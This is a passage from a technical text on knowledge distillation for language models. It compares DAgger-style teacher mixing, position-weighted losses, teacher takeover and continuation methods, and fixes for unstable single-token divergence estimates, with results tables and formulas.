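| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student first, then teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

All of this training ran on four A100 graphics processors. The 4B student's lead of 3.9 points over on-policy distillation is a difference of 18 tasks. If the two results were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points, so the evidence from this student alone is modest. The 8B student's lead of 3.6 points strengthens the evidence somewhat.

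The cause of the lead is less clear, because the states and the loss changed together. On-policy distillation used the student's own runs and the reverse divergence on the student's tokens, while the turn-by-turn method used mixed runs and log loss on the teacher's actions. The last two rows of the table isolate the effect of the states better, because they share a loss, source of labels and training settings. Mixing turn by turn was 2.5 to 2.8 points better, but this compares two ways of involving the teacher and does not show how well DAgger would work if the student acted alone.

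The teacher's share of the turns began at 100% and never fell below 60%. At 60%, the chance that the student takes all of the next five turns is only 1%, so it rarely has to act in states produced by a long series of its own decisions. DAgger's guarantee gives no useful bound here, because the teacher's share stays far above $1/T$, which is 1% for runs of 100 turns. The training also discarded runs that ended without a valid submission, which probably removed many of the states in which the student was stuck.

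The teacher helped most early in training. After about 3,000 training examples, the 4B student solved 20% of a 100-task subset with turn-by-turn mixing and 13% with on-policy distillation. As in Super Mario Bros., the expert's actions probably kept a weak learner from getting stuck.

Li and colleagues also measured how far students diverged from the teacher in the students' own runs. When students imitated recorded runs, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. The further training had made them match the teacher less closely in the situations they reached themselves. With both mixed methods, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

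### When the teacher reads text it would never write

DAgger's theory assumes that the expert can act well in every state the learner reaches, but a teacher model may never have been trained on anything like a weak student's confused argument. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a test in which a teacher finished mathematics answers begun by a student. The longer the student's part, the less often the teacher reached the correct result, until its accuracy was close to the student's own. In DAgger's terms, even the expert often could not recover, so its labels gave little information about how to do so.

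The same work compared early and late labels, using a 0.6-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Training on only the first 30% of each answer worked about as well as training on all of it, while training on only the last 30% brought almost no improvement. One likely reason is that the teacher has difficulty with long prefixes. Another may be that the end of an answer contains fewer decisions, since much of it follows from the method chosen at the start. If a fixed cut-off works as well as the first 30%, students could stop generating early, which would save much of the compute used for sampling.

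The proposed fix gives later tokens less weight. Let $g_k$ be the absolute difference between the two models' log probabilities for token $k$. The weight of token $t$ is

$$w_t=1-\frac{\sum_{k<t}g_k}{\sum_{k<T}g_k},$$

which is 1 at the start of an answer and falls to 0 at the end, faster where the models disagree more. This changes the loss but not how the student generates its prefixes. For a 4-billion-parameter student with a 30-billion-parameter teacher, the score on the 2025 AIME after 10 updates rose from 42.4% to 49.3%. This is the 6.9-point improvement given in the abstract of *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation*. By the end of training the lead was only 1.7 points, so the main benefit was speed.

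*Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the teacher take over partway through the student's answer. The student writes until it chooses a token that is not among the teacher's most likely tokens. The teacher replaces that token and keeps writing until it produces one that is among the student's most likely tokens, then returns control. This resembles HG-DAgger, except that a rule, rather than a human driver, determines when control switches. The loss is the reverse divergence on the student's tokens and the forward divergence on the teacher's.

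With a 30-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, this raised average accuracy on mathematics tests by 3.28 points over ordinary on-policy distillation. Since both the states and the loss changed, the overall comparison does not show how much each contributed. The method overtook ordinary distillation after 60 updates, compared with a full run of 279, but each update takes more computation because the two models alternate in generating text, so fewer updates do not necessarily mean less computation. A simple implementation with two separate programs was so slow that Wu and colleagues built a combined one, which ran 21 times faster with the untrained student and 71 times faster with the trained one.

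Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Should Think Ahead*, leave the student's answer intact and add short continuations by the teacher at the points of greatest disagreement. They found that a teacher becomes more certain of its predictions as it continues in its own words, but not as it reads further text by the student. Longer continuations therefore give less noisy labels, but they also lead away from the states the student will reach, which brings back the original problem of behavior cloning. For a continuation of $m$ tokens, their bound on the error has the form

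$$\frac Am+B\kappa m,$$

where $A$ reflects the noise in the labels, $\kappa$ limits the average disagreement per token, and $B$ is a constant. The bound is smallest at $m=\sqrt{A/(B\kappa)}$, so four times as much disagreement halves the best length. In practice, the method estimates both effects and picks a length for each continuation separately.

### Instability from single tokens

An extreme label can destabilise training even if the rest are sound. If the student writes a token to which it assigned a probability of 20% and the teacher assigned one in a million, the single-token estimate of the reverse divergence is 12.2, more than twice the value for "banana". A few such tokens can dominate an update. Xing and colleagues compared several remedies, using a student with 1.5 billion parameters and a mathematics teacher with 7 billion. The scores are averages over three sets of competition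 problems.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 41.3% |
| On-policy distillation with single-token estimates | 46.8% |
| The same, with a limit on extreme values | 47.9% |
| The same, leaving out tokens with extreme values | 47.7% |
| The same, with the forward divergence for those tokens | 49.0% |
| Full method, which also uses teacher-written openings | 49.9% |
| Forward divergence alone, over the teacher's likeliest tokens | 1.4% |

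Limiting or leaving out extreme values changes only the loss, so the gain of about one point does not come from choosing states differently. The full method replaces the fixed limit with a random draw. For each token, it keeps the ordinary loss with probability $\min(\pi^*/\pi,1)$ and otherwise uses the forward divergence, so it usually uses the forward divergence when the teacher assigns the token a much lower probability than the student does. The teacher also generates the openings of some answers, which does change the states.

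The last row shows the effect of approximating the forward divergence, a standard distillation loss. Computing it over only the teacher's most likely tokens destroyed nearly all of the student's ability. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the missing part of the vocabulary, which they say distorts the update at every token. But the same approximation improved the result when they used it only for tokens on which the teacher and student strongly disagreed.
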